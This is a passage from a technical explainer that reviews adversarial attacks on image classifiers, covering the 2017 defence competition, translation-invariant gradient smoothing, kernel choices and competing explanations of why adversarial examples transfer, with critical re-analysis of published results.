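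The winning defence, from team TsAIL, removes the perturbation with a second neural network, called a denoiser, before classifying the image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a denoiser in the usual way, to make the cleaned image match the original photograph pixel by pixel. On adversarial images at ε = 16, computed on networks that included Inception v3, the denoiser reduced the average pixel error by more than half, but Inception v3's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining errors grew from layer to layer in the classifier, and near the output they were almost as large as without the denoiser.

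Their high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) therefore trains on a different loss:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here x is the clean photograph, x̂ is the denoised image, and f_l is the output of a layer near the end of the classifier. The denoiser no longer has to restore the pixels, only the classifier's response to them. When f_l was the logits, accuracy on the same adversarial images was 69.2%, compared with 58.0% for an Inception v3 trained with ensemble adversarial training. The denoised images differed more from the originals in pixel values than the adversarial images did. For the competition, the team trained denoisers for four classifiers on 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterative attacks on several networks at once, and averaged the four classifiers' logits.

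R&P in front of IncRes-v2ens came second. The contest version narrowed the range of side lengths to 310–330, flipped the image with probability 0.5 and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. This version raised the defence score of IncRes-v2ens from 77.3% to 92.4%. Anil Thomas, who came third with 91.5%, applied a series of transformations to the image, including JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming.

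The table shows how often each attack fooled each target, in percent. The two averages over three targets are recomputed from the published rates.

| Target | I-FGSM | DI²-FGSM | MI-FGSM | M-DI²-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD (TsAIL) | 14.0 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| R&P | 35.6 | 58.4 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| Anil Thomas | 30.9 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 64.4 |
| *Average of the three defences* | 26.8 | 43.0 | 35.7 | 51.4 |
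| Inc-v3, single-step adversarial training | 98.2 | 91.5 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 96.4 | 90.7 | 95.4 | 92.4 |
| Inc-v3 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| *Average of the three baselines* | 97.9 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 94.5 |
| *Published average of all six* | 62.4 | 68.1 | 66.4 | 73.0 |

Xie and colleagues reported that M-DI²-FGSM raised the average success rate from the winning attack's 66.4% to 73.0%. But all three baselines were among the eight surrogates, so half of that average measures white-box success. Including them overstates M-DI²-FGSM's success against the three defences, which was 51.4%, and understates its improvement there, which was 15.7 points. On the three baselines, the average fell by 2.6 points because random resizing makes an attack fit its own surrogates less closely.

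That gain is too large to be due to chance. The winning entry's official competition results differ from this rerun of the same attack by 1.3 to 2.7 points on each defence, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the random choice of ε.

The largest gain, 24 points, was on R&P. There the attacker had IncRes-v2ens among the surrogates and applied almost the same random transformation as the defence, so the result is closer to the white-box attack of Athalye and colleagues (2018) than to a transfer attack on an unknown network. The 18-point gain on Thomas's defence is better evidence of transfer. Xie and colleagues stress that this defence's transformations differ a lot from their own, though its shifting and zooming are much like their padding and resizing.

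Against HGD, the combined attack beat MI-FGSM by only 5 points and did slightly worse than DI²-FGSM without momentum. HGD doesn't move or resize the image, so optimizing on resized copies doesn't directly help an attacker against it. Its denoisers had also trained on adversarial examples from iterative attacks on many networks, like the one used here. Two of HGD's four classifiers, both trained by ensemble adversarial training, were among the surrogates, so the attacker again had access to part of the target.

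Stronger attacks on HGD already existed. Huang's entry fooled every defence in the competition, including HGD, on at least 34.1% of images, compared with 20.0% for M-DI²-FGSM. It used different surrogates, though, and the random choice of ε may account for a few points of the gap. The most effective entry reduced HGD's accuracy to 11.8%.

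## How does smoothing the gradient get past the defended networks?

Even when attackers combined momentum, random resizing and six surrogates, they fooled the defended networks much less often than normally trained ones. Dong and colleagues (2019) proposed that the defended networks rely on different parts of a photograph to classify it than normally trained networks do.

Dong and colleagues' evidence comes from class activation mapping, which draws a heat map of how much each area of an image adds to the score for a label. They compared three normally trained networks (Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152) with four defences. The normally trained networks had similar maps, which differed from those of the defences. Dong and colleagues call the highlighted areas discriminative regions. These might move because adversarial training teaches the network from different images, or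 because a defence alters the image before classifying it. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient at a single photograph gets a change fitted to the surrogate's regions, which may have little effect on a defence that uses other regions.

The maps are only an illustration. The paper doesn't measure how much the regions differ over many photographs, or whether examples transfer worse when the regions differ more, so the diagnosis is a hypothesis that motivated the attack.

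### From shifted copies to one smoothed gradient

To make an example depend less on the surrogate's regions, Dong and colleagues optimise it for many slightly shifted copies of the image at once. The attacker maximises

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x*), y)

where Tᵢⱼ moves the image by i pixels in one direction and j pixels in the other, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that copy. Both i and j run from −k to k, and the perturbation bound stays the same. This is expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, with shifts as the only transformation.

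With k = 7 there are 15 × 15 = 225 shifted copies, so a ten-step attack would need 2,250 backward passes instead of 10. The attacker could sample a few shifts at random, but Dong and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only one gradient per step. They chose shifts over rotations and rescaling because the shortcut depends on using shifts.

The derivation starts with an exact step. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so the attacker can treat each copy separately. If the image moves 3 pixels to the right, the pixel value from column 50 ends up in column 53. The attacker computes the gradient on the moved image and then shifts the result 3 columns back to the left, so that each entry lines up with its original pixel:

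∇ₓ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(∇J at Tᵢⱼ(x))

This still takes (2k+1)² gradients. The saving comes from an approximation, which Dong and colleagues assume for shifts of up to 10 pixels:

∇J at Tᵢⱼ(x) ≈ ∇J at x

One gradient now serves for every copy. The attacker computes it on the unshifted image, shifts it in all 225 ways and adds up the results with their weights. Each entry becomes a weighted average of the gradient values around it. This operation is a convolution, written W ∗ ∇ₓJ, and the grid of weights W is its kernel. The one-step version of the attack, TI-FGSM, is

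x* = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x, y))

An iterative translation-invariant (TI) attack uses the smoothed gradient instead of the plain one at every step. TI-MI-FGSM adds momentum, and TI-DIM adds both momentum and random resizing. A convolution takes very little time compared with a backward pass, so these attacks take about as long as the versions without smoothing.

### Does the approximation hold?

Dong and colleagues justify the approximation on the grounds that convolutional networks are supposed to recognise an object wherever it is in the image. To check this, they shifted 1,000 images by −10 to 10 pixels along each axis, giving 441 positions, and averaged the loss at each position on the four normally trained networks. The loss changed smoothly and, in their judgement, stayed close to its value for the unshifted images.

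That check measures the loss, but the approximation concerns the gradient. The difference matters because the attack would gain nothing from averaging over shifts if the network ignored small shifts completely. Suppose such a network has a large gradient at the tip of a dog's ear. If the image moves 3 pixels to the right, the large gradient moves with the ear, and shifting the gradient back returns it to its original place. All 225 copies then contribute the same gradient, so their average is the plain gradient, with no smoothing.

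The convolution follows if the gradient stays at the same place in the frame when the image shifts, but a flat loss is no evidence of that. In real networks the gradient probably moves partly with the image, so the smoothed gradient may be quite different from the true average over shifted copies. The case for the method therefore rests on its success rates. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs*, treat it simply as a Gaussian blur of the gradient. Some later attacks use real copies again. Zhou (2025), in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, computes gradients on an ensemble of rescaled and repositioned inputs.

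### What the smoothing does to one pixel value

A small kernel shows how the convolution can reverse a step. With k = 1, the linear kernel of Dong and colleagues is a 3 × 3 grid with weights of 4/16 in the centre, 2/16 at each side and 1/16 at each corner. Suppose that a pixel value has a gradient of −3 and its eight neighbours all have positive gradients:

| Position | Gradient values | Weight of each | Contribution |
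|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1/16 | 7/16 |
| Sides | 1, 1, 3, 2 | 2/16 | 14/16 |
| Centre | −3 | 4/16 | −12/16 |
| Smoothed value | | | 9/16 ≈ 0.56 |

FGSM would lower this pixel value by 16, because the pixel's own gradient is negative. TI-FGSM raises it by 16, along with its neighbours. The centre pixel's gradient would have to be below −5.25 to stay negative after smoothing.

Momentum also stops weak gradients from reversing a step, but it averages over the attack's steps, whereas the convolution averages over neighbouring pixels. With a 15 × 15 kernel, the averages for two adjacent pixels share 210 of their 225 positions, so adjacent pixel values usually change in the same direction. The changes then form smooth patches instead of fine grain, and in the examples Dong and colleagues show, they become smoother as the kernel grows.

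### The shape and size of the kernel

Dong and colleagues reasoned that copies with larger shifts should get lower weights, so that the example still works well on the unshifted image. They compared a uniform kernel, which weights all copies equally, with two kernels that follow this rule. The weights are proportional to (1 − |i|/(k+1)) · (1 − |j|/(k+1)) in the linear kernel and to exp(−(i² + j²)/(2σ²)) in the Gaussian kernel, where σ sets the kernel's width.

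The table shows success rates for examples computed on Inception v3, in percent, as averages over the eight defences in their tests.

| Attack | No smoothing | Uniform | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 24.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 26.8 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| DIM | 19.7 | 29.8 | 40.0 | 41.1 |

Even the uniform kernel doubled the success rate of FGSM. The linear and Gaussian kernels did better, particularly with DIM, and differed little from each other. Dong and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel from then on.

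They also varied the length of the Gaussian kernel from 1, which leaves the gradient unchanged, to 21. Against five of the defences, success rates rose at first and levelled off after about 15 × 15, the size they adopted. They chose the kernel's shape and size by testing on defences that also appear in the final results, which an attacker with no access to the target couldn't do. Because the curves are flat beyond 15, the exact size probably matters little.

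The width of the Gaussian is less clear. The paper sets σ = k/√3 "to make the radius of the kernel be 3σ", but a radius of 3σ requires σ = k/3. With k = 7, the paper's formula gives σ = 4.04, which puts the edge of the kernel only 1.73σ from the centre, while k/3 gives σ = 2.33.

Independent implementations follow the 3σ reading. Torchattacks, a public library of attacks, sets the radius to 3 and refers its users to the paper's own description. In the library's code for a related attack, Torchattacks builds the kernel from points spaced evenly between −3σ and 3σ. Another public program, *attacker.py*, does the same. The choice changes how concentrated a 15 × 15 kernel is:

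| Kernel | Weight of the centre | Share of the weight in the central 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.4% | 22% |
| Linear | 1.6% | 47% |
| Gaussian, σ = k/√3 | 1.1% | 43% |
| Gaussian, σ = k/3 | 2.9% | 76% |

With σ = k/√3, the Gaussian kernel is almost the same as the linear one, while with σ = k/3 it is much narrower. An isolated gradient value keeps its sign against opposing neighbours only if it is about 89 times their weighted average with the wide kernel, or 33 times with the narrow one. The paper's text doesn't make clear which width produced its results. The choice probably doesn't change the conclusions, because the linear and Gaussian kernels scored within 3 points of each other on average, but anyone who reproduces the attack has to choose a width.

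A bigger difference is in the library's default settings. By default, TIFGSM in Torchattacks takes ten steps without momentum at ε = 8 and applies random resizing with probability 0.5. The paper's TI-FGSM takes a single step of ε = 16 and never resizes the image, so "TI-FGSM" results produced with the library's defaults are for a different attack.

### Results on eight defences

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on the three defended networks and the three best defences from the 2017 competition (HGD, R&P and the third-placed entry). They also tested it on two methods by Chuan Guo and colleagues that alter the image before classification. One compresses the image as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail. The other, total variance minimisation (TVM), keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the rest so that neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible. The iterative attacks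 took ten steps of 1.6, and DIM resized the image with probability 0.7.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, smoothing the gradient raised FGSM's success rate on IncRes-v2ens from 7.0% to 22.3%, MI-FGSM's from 9.5% to 25.8% and DIM's from 13.0% to 37.4%. Smoothed FGSM, which takes one step, therefore succeeded more often than unsmoothed DIM, which takes ten steps and uses both momentum and resizing.

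The table gives the percentage success rates of DIM with and without smoothing, for two single surrogates and for all four normally trained networks attacked together.

| Target | Inc-v3: DIM | Inc-v3: TI-DIM | IncRes-v2: DIM | IncRes-v2: TI-DIM | Four surrogates: DIM | Four surrogates: TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 24.2 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 61.3 | 66.0 | 84.8 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.3 | 47.1 | 40.0 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 82.7 |
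| IncRes-v2ens | 13.0 | 37.4 | 27.9 | 59.5 | 45.9 | 78.0 |
| HGD | 9.7 | 38.3 | 32.4 | 58.7 | 57.7 | 82.6 |
| R&P | 13.3 | 36.8 | 30.2 | 61.4 | 51.7 | 81.4 |
| Third-placed entry | 18.0 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 83.1 |
| JPEG | 30.7 | 37.0 | 47.2 | 55.7 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| TVM | 24.4 | 44.2 | 41.7 | 66.2 | 64.1 | 79.8 |
| *Average* | 19.7 | 41.1 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 82.0 |

The 82% average in the last column is the paper's main result. The attacker used no defended network as a surrogate and used knowledge of the defences only to choose the kernel.

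Zou and colleagues reproduced this result by running TI-DIM with the same four surrogates. Their success rates were 83.8%, 83.1% and 78.5% on the three defended networks, and within a percentage point of the originals on the three competition defences. They used the same collection of images, though, so this doesn't test whether the result holds for other photographs.

The eight targets aren't independent tests. R&P puts random resizing in front of IncRes-v2ens, and the attack success rates against the two are within four points of each other in every TI-DIM column. Some successes may also be images that a defence misclassifies without any attack, so the true effect may be a few points smaller. Neither point explains the gap between DIM and TI-DIM, because both attacks were tested on the same targets and images.

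Smoothing made the largest relative difference against HGD. FGSM examples from Inception v3 fooled it on 2.1% of images, compared with 18.4% for TI-FGSM. With four surrogates, smoothing raised MI-FGSM's success rate on HGD from 38.6% to 73.3%, so the denoisers gave much less protection against smooth changes than against fine-grained ones.

JPEG compression is the one defence where smoothing helped little. Smoothing added 6 points to DIM's success rate from Inception v3 and only 0.9 points with four surrogates, where DIM without smoothing had already reached 82.5%. Compression was the weakest of the eight defences against unsmoothed DIM in every column, so smoothing had little room to improve the attack.

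### How smoothing combines with the other changes

With four surrogates, the average success rate over the eight defences was 45.6% for MI-FGSM, 61.9% for DIM, 72.8% for TI-MI-FGSM and 82.0% for TI-DIM. Smoothing alone added 27 points to MI-FGSM, and random resizing alone added 16. Resizing added only 9 points on top of smoothing, perhaps because there was less room for improvement.

With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, resizing added 5 points without smoothing and nearly 12 with it. Zou and colleagues saw the same interaction when they enlarged the range of random sizes. Bigger sizes made attacks without smoothing transfer worse, while the smoothed attack kept improving until the frame was about 520 pixels wide. They suggest that resizing leaves horizontal and vertical stripes in the gradient that survive blurring, so the combined attack loses less information. They support this with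 pictures of the stripes and the success rates, but they didn't test it separately from the other effects of resizing.

The gain from smoothing also depends on the sign step. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues repeated their tests under an L2 bound that allows a root-mean-square change of at most 10. These attacks move each pixel value in proportion to its gradient. With four surrogates, plain FGSM's success rate averaged 20.9% over the eight defences, close to its 21.4% under the usual bound. Smoothing raised the average by more than 14 points under the usual bound but by less than one point under the L2 bound, where it lowered the success rate on four of the eight defences.

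The smaller change allowed by the L2 bound can't easily explain this, because the two baselines are nearly equal. A likelier reason is that the sign function moves every pixel value in a smoothed patch by the full 16 units, however small the averaged gradient. Without the sign function, areas with small gradients hardly change. Under the L2 bound, iterative attacks gained more, with smoothing raising DIM's average from 49.9% to 62.4%, but this was less than the 20-point gain under the usual bound.

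### The cost on normally trained networks

The results so far are for defended targets. Against normally trained networks, Dong and colleagues used a smaller 7 × 7 Gaussian kernel, reasoning that these networks have discriminative regions similar to the surrogate's. The table shows how many percentage points smoothing added on six normally trained targets. Each range covers all four surrogates but excludes attacks on the surrogate itself.

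| Attack | Inc-v3, Inc-v4, IncRes-v2 and Res-v2-152 | VGG-16 | Res-v1-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +1.1 to +8.2 | +12.3 to +14.8 | +8.1 to +9.6 |
| MI-FGSM | +0.7 to +5.3 | +10.5 to +15.1 | +8.1 to +10.9 |
| DIM | −3.9 to +2.8 | +11.0 to +11.9 | +8.4 to +10.0 |

Smoothing helped only slightly against the four networks that also served as surrogates, and it sometimes made DIM less successful. For example, DIM's success rate when transferring from ResNet v2-152 to Inception v4 fell from 77.8% to 73.9%. Smoothing also lowered FGSM's success rate on the surrogates by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, but the iterative attacks still fooled their surrogates on at least 97% of images.

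The gains on VGG-16 and ResNet v1-152 don't fit the diagnosis. Both are normally trained, and ResNet v1-152 is one of the three networks for which Dong and colleagues showed similar attention maps. If smoothing worked by compensating for differences in the regions networks attend to, it should have added little on these two. The paper doesn't discuss this, but one possible explanation is that both networks usually take 224 × 224 images. Shrinking a 299 × 299 image averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine-grained changes more than smooth ones.

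The appendix has no results for the 15 × 15 kernel on normally trained networks, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would lose by using it there. Other work suggests there is a loss. Zou and colleagues cite a 2019 test in which a smaller kernel did better when the attacker used several surrogates. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that adversarial examples made by a trained generator network transferred less well as the Gaussian kernel grew.

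The same paper reports a related pattern when training the generator with Inception v3 as the surrogate. After the first pass through the training images, the generator's changes were smooth and transferred well to adversarially trained networks. By the tenth pass, the changes had strong local patterns and transferred better to normally trained networks. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained therefore has to guess how smooth to make the change, or try several kernel sizes.

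## Why do these changes make adversarial examples transfer?

The papers that introduced the three changes each proposed a reason why the change should work, and other researchers have since proposed more. All of these explanations predict that the changed attacks transfer better than I-FGSM, so we can't use that result to choose between them. Their predictions differ on which targets should become easier to fool and which kinds of perturbation should fool them.

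### Overfitting to the surrogate

In 2017, Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial example to training a network, and predicted that other techniques that help networks generalise, such as stochastic gradient descent, should help attacks too. Stochastic gradient descent computes each update on a small random sample of the training data. Random resizing, which appeared the next year, similarly uses one randomly resized copy of the image at each step.

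The main evidence is that adversarial examples from I-FGSM usually transfer worse as it takes more steps, and that random resizing removes this decline. However, Tao and colleagues explain the decline about as well by proposing that I-FGSM overshoots and oscillates.

The analogy with training fits the choice of surrogates less well. The comparisons of surrogate sets suggested that adding defended networks probably weakens the attack. Under the analogy, adding two of the defended networks to the surrogates should help an attacker fool the third, because training data should help most when they resemble the test data. The analogy also doesn't explain what the example overfits to, which most of the other explanations address.

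### Larger changes

Dong and colleagues also suggested that steadier updates help by increasing the perturbation's L2 norm. The norm can increase substantially, because ten steps of 1.6 would change a pixel value by about 5 units (root mean square) if their signs were random, compared with 16 if all the signs agreed.

The FGSM results already rule out size as the only reason. The attacks with an L2 bound in the appendix to the 2017 paper provide a second test. A one-step attack uses the whole bound, so no attack under the same bound can make a larger change. An iterative attack with the same total step length matches it only if all its steps point the same way. The table shows success rates on the hold-out network, in percent, with the other six networks as surrogates.

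| Hold-out network | One step | Iterative | Iterative with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | 52.7 | 65.3 | 89.7 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 35.4 | 29.5 | 59.8 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 66.5 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 32.4 | 19.9 | 56.4 |

Momentum beat the one-step attack by 24 to 29 points on the defended networks without a larger perturbation, so the direction of the perturbation must matter a great deal. Size may still explain part of momentum's gain over the plain iterative attack, which uses less of the perturbation bound.

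### Image regions

The 2019 paper on translation-invariant attacks proposed that smoothing helps because defended networks rely on different regions of the image than normally trained ones do. Later work has found that normally trained networks also differ from one another in this way. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) shows a photograph of a snake that two networks label identically, although ResNet-18 focuses on the belly and the transformer Swin on the head and tail. The paper hypothesizes that perturbations transfer better when they cover the regions that matter to all the networks. If so, smoothing should also help adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 transfer to Swin, even though neither network is defended.

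*Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a similar argument to explain why adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than normally trained ones in its tests. The argument relies on integrated gradients, a method that scores how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. According to the paper, perturbations made with adversarially trained surrogates tend to target general features that many networks use, while those made with normally trained surrogates are more localised. Attacks also transferred well between some closely related networks without adversarial training, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, and the paper attributes this to similar learned features.

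These maps show which image regions the networks rely on, but not that a mismatch causes an attack to fail. The finding about surrogates doesn't always hold. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found that robust surrogates weakened attacks on a normally trained target.

### Low frequencies

Another explanation concerns the perturbation's texture. The discrete cosine transform rewrites a grid of numbers as a weighted sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form broad patches, while high-frequency waves form fine grain. Researchers had already found that low-frequency perturbations did well against defences, but possibly only because the attacker had a smaller space to search.

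Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, designed an experiment to separate the two possibilities. They ran the momentum attack with a mask M that sets the weights of some wave patterns to zero, and followed the gradient of

J(x + M(δ), y)

where δ is the perturbation. The attack therefore optimised whatever part of the perturbation would survive the mask. Four masks kept the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band or a random selection, and each kept the same number of patterns, n × n out of 299 × 299. The researchers tried n = 256, 128, 64 and 32. At n = 128, only 18% of the patterns remain, and the fastest wave that the low-frequency mask keeps repeats about every five pixels.

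The main target was IncRes-v2ens, both alone and behind the preprocessing steps of the top four defences from the 2017 competition: the denoiser, random resizing and padding, Thomas's series of transformations, and a median filter. NASNet-Large, a normally trained network, was included for comparison. The test used 1,000 images. Untargeted attacks used ε = 16 and one or ten steps, while targeted attacks used ε = 32 and ten steps.

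When the attacker had the weights of IncRes-v2ens, keeping only low frequencies improved the one-step untargeted attack and the ten-step targeted attack, but not the ten-step untargeted attack, which already succeeded consistently without a mask. On NASNet-Large, the low-frequency mask made the attack worse.

Low-frequency examples computed on IncRes-v2ens did much better than unrestricted ones when tested on the same network behind each preprocessing step. They fooled the network exactly as often with the denoiser as without it.

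Sharma and colleagues tested transfer from four sets of surrogates: Inception v3 alone, three normally trained networks, one adversarially trained network, and three adversarially trained ones. Averaged over the 20 pairings of these sets with the five defended targets, the low-frequency mask clearly improved untargeted attacks. It didn't help targeted attacks or improve transfer from normally trained surrogates to NASNet-Large.

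In all three settings, the low-frequency mask beat the other masks, so a smaller search space can't explain its success. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences had reduced vulnerability mostly outside the low frequencies. Low-frequency examples fooled the defended networks about as easily as the undefended one.

They left open whether networks are inherently harder to protect at low frequencies or adversarial training rarely produces low-frequency examples. The second possibility is plausible because the three defended networks were trained on adversarial examples made with single steps along unsmoothed gradients. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) add in *Guessing Smart* that most attacks produce high-frequency patterns, and that the winning defences in the 2017 competition were designed to filter them out.

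The perturbations with this advantage are also easier to see. At ε = 16, people can see the low-frequency perturbations with n of 128 or less, although the photographs remain recognisable. Two perturbations with the same ε can therefore differ a lot in how noticeable they are.

The pattern also reversed on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Sharma and colleagues attacked a network defended by multi-step adversarial training, with ε = 8 and ten steps. When the attacker had the weights, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 26.5% with only the lowest 4 × 4. With examples from another adversarially trained network, it fell from 38.1% to 20.0%. They attributed the reversal to the small images, which lack a rich range of frequencies. But the network was also trained differently, on multi-step examples, and the experiment can't separate the effect of image size from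 that of training.

Brunner and colleagues found a case where low frequencies help against an undefended network. Their attack sees only the labels the target returns. It starts from a photograph that already has the wanted label and moves towards the photograph under attack, taking random sideways steps along the way. Within 15,000 queries to a normally trained Inception v3, it succeeded on 33% of images when the steps used pixel-by-pixel random noise and 57% when they used smooth noise. This is compatible with the results of Sharma and colleagues, because smooth noise gives an attacker without a gradient a better guess, and an attacker with a gradient doesn't need to guess.

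### Is gradient smoothing just a blur?

If transfer depends on low frequencies, the TI attack may work simply as a Gaussian blur, which is how Zou and colleagues interpret it. Sharma and colleagues report that an earlier attack, the winning entry in a 2018 attack competition, also applied a Gaussian filter to the gradient at each step.

A blur weakens high frequencies much more than low ones. With the 15 × 15 kernel and σ = 7/3, a wave along one axis that repeats every 20 pixels keeps about 77% of its strength, while one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps less than 1%. The sign step then restores some high frequencies, because it turns the smooth gradient into patches with sharp edges. The TI perturbation is therefore less strictly limited to low frequencies than one made with the mask, but both consist mainly of broad patches.

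Both the low-frequency explanation and the image-region explanation predict a large gain on defended networks and a small one on normally trained networks. Several other results support the low-frequency explanation.

The strongest evidence is the attack on IncRes-v2ens with its own weights. The low-frequency mask still improved the one-step attack, even though the surrogate and the target were the same network and so relied on the same regions. Replacing the mask with a 7 × 7 Gaussian filter gave the same pattern of results.

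The size of the kernel is also hard to reconcile with the region explanation. A 15 × 15 kernel mixes gradients from at most 7 pixels away in each direction, about 2% of the image's width. The heat maps differ over much larger distances, so smoothing could spread a change around the edge of a snake's belly but couldn't move it to the head.

If shrinking the images for VGG-16 and ResNet v1-152 removes fine detail, low frequencies would also explain the unexpected gains on those networks.

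The low-frequency explanation fits poorly with the results on JPEG compression. Compression discards fine detail, so smoothing should have helped a lot against it, but it helped little. Much of the unsmoothed perturbation evidently survived the compression. Neither explanation accounts for the one-step results under the L2 bound, where smoothing hardly helped, though it should have whether it worked by matching regions or by avoiding fine detail.

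### Similar gradients and a smoother loss

A change computed on one network raises another network's loss if it points partly along the second network's gradient. For a small change δ, the rise in the target's loss is approximately

‖δ‖₂ · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between g and δ. This helps to explain why examples transfer even though Liu and colleagues found different networks' gradients almost at right angles. Among lists of 268,203 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in size. A cosine of 0.02 also looks like a right angle, but it raises the target's loss about ten times as much as a typical random change of the same length would.

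The usual measure of gradient similarity is the average of this cosine over a set of photographs, with each network's gradient taken at the clean image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that this measure can mislead for robust classifiers, because most of their gradient values are close to zero but the cosine counts every pixel as active. The paper instead maps which pixels an attacker can use, without relying on the exact size of each gradient value.

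The approximation above holds only while the gradients stay roughly constant. If the surrogate's gradient changes quickly, a direction computed at one point is soon out of date. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) starts from a theoretical lower bound on transfer that depends on gradient similarity and smoothness, meaning how little a network's gradient varies as the input changes. It uses these to explain why surrogates trained on very small adversarial perturbations transfer better than normally trained ones. As the training perturbations grow, the surrogate becomes steadily smoother but its gradients become less similar to those of other networks, so a little adversarial training improves transfer but a lot harms it.

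This trade-off may explain why studies disagree about adversarially trained surrogates. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, networks with single-step adversarial training were poor surrogates, but *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained surrogates did better. Djilani and colleagues note that their surrogates were extremely robust, while those in the work on little robustness were mildly robust.

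*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found a similar result. It varied β, a setting that controls how strongly a network favours simple functions, in pretrained CLIP models, which learn from pairs of images and captions. It then computed 5,000 adversarial examples on each version with FGSM and PGD, using CIFAR-10 images and an ε of about 8. The surrogates with the strongest preference for simplicity (β = 0.7) produced the most transferable examples. Based on an exception at β = 0.9, the paper suggests that a more robust surrogate can transfer worse.

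These experiments change the surrogate, whereas momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing don't change its weights. The idea applies most directly to random resizing. Averaging the gradients from many randomly resized copies of an image gives the gradient of their average loss, which varies less from point to point than the loss of a single copy. Momentum averages gradients from successive points along the attack's path, with a similar effect. The TI convolution averages neighbouring pixels within one gradient, which makes the perturbation smoother across the image but doesn't make the loss smoother as the input changes.

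Researchers also disagree about whether finished adversarial examples transfer better when the loss around them is flat, and Djilani and colleagues describe the evidence as conflicting.

### Interactions between parts of the perturbation

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, proposed that examples transfer badly when the parts of the perturbation depend heavily on one another. They divided each perturbation into a 16 × 16 grid of squares and measured the effect of any set S of squares by

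v(S) = (highest logit of a wrong label) − (logit of the correct label)

when only the squares in S are applied to the photograph. A positive value means that the network mislabels the image.

For a perturbation with only two parts, i and j, the interaction is

I = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

Suppose the correct label leads by 6 on the clean photograph, so v(∅) = −6. Part i alone reduces the lead to 4, part j alone reduces it to 5, and both together make a wrong label win by 1. The interaction is 1 + 4 + 5 − 6 = 4. The parts gain 2 and 1 points separately but 7 together, so 4 of the 7 points come from combining them.

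With more than two parts, the calculation compares the same four cases for every possible set of the other parts and averages the results, giving each set size equal weight. This average equals the change in part i's Shapley value when part j is present. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings according to what each member contributes. A full calculation for 256 squares would need too many sets to be feasible, but Wang and colleagues proved that the average interaction can be computed from only 514 images: the full perturbation, the clean image, each square's perturbation alone, and the perturbation with each square removed in turn.

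#### Interactions as curvature

For small perturbations, the theory connects directly to smoothness. If v measures the rise in the loss, the interaction between pixel values a and b is approximately

I_ab ≈ δ_a · H_ab · δ_b

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the input changes. The sum over all pairs is δᵀHδ, the curvature of the loss along the perturbation multiplied by the perturbation's squared length. If the surrogate's loss is smooth, the interactions are small.

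Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, used this approximation to describe long attacks. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, an attack with many tiny steps of total length β moves (e^(βλ) − 1)/(βλ) times as far as a single step of length β. This factor is 1 when λ = 0 and about 3.2 when βλ = 2. A long attack therefore concentrates on the directions in which the surrogate's loss curves most. This explains overfitting more specifically than the comparison with training does.

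Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial examples with strong interactions transfer poorly because networks differ in which label they rank second. If the surrogate ranks "dog" second for a photograph of a cat, the attack may push the image towards "dog", which does little against a network that ranks "horse" second. Perturbations with weaker interactions spread their effect over several wrong labels, which makes them less specific to the surrogate. This argument rests on assumptions about how networks differ, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer can't be analysed mathematically without such assumptions.

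#### The proof for momentum

Wang and colleagues proved that momentum reduces the average interaction compared with a plain multi-step attack, but only for a simplified version of MI-FGSM. They replaced the running sum with the average of all gradients so far, which is a minor change because a sum and an average have the same sign. They also left out the division by the L1 norm, the sign step and the clipping, and approximated the loss by a quadratic function. Leaving out the sign step is the most serious of these changes, because that step moves every pixel value equally far, however small its gradient is.

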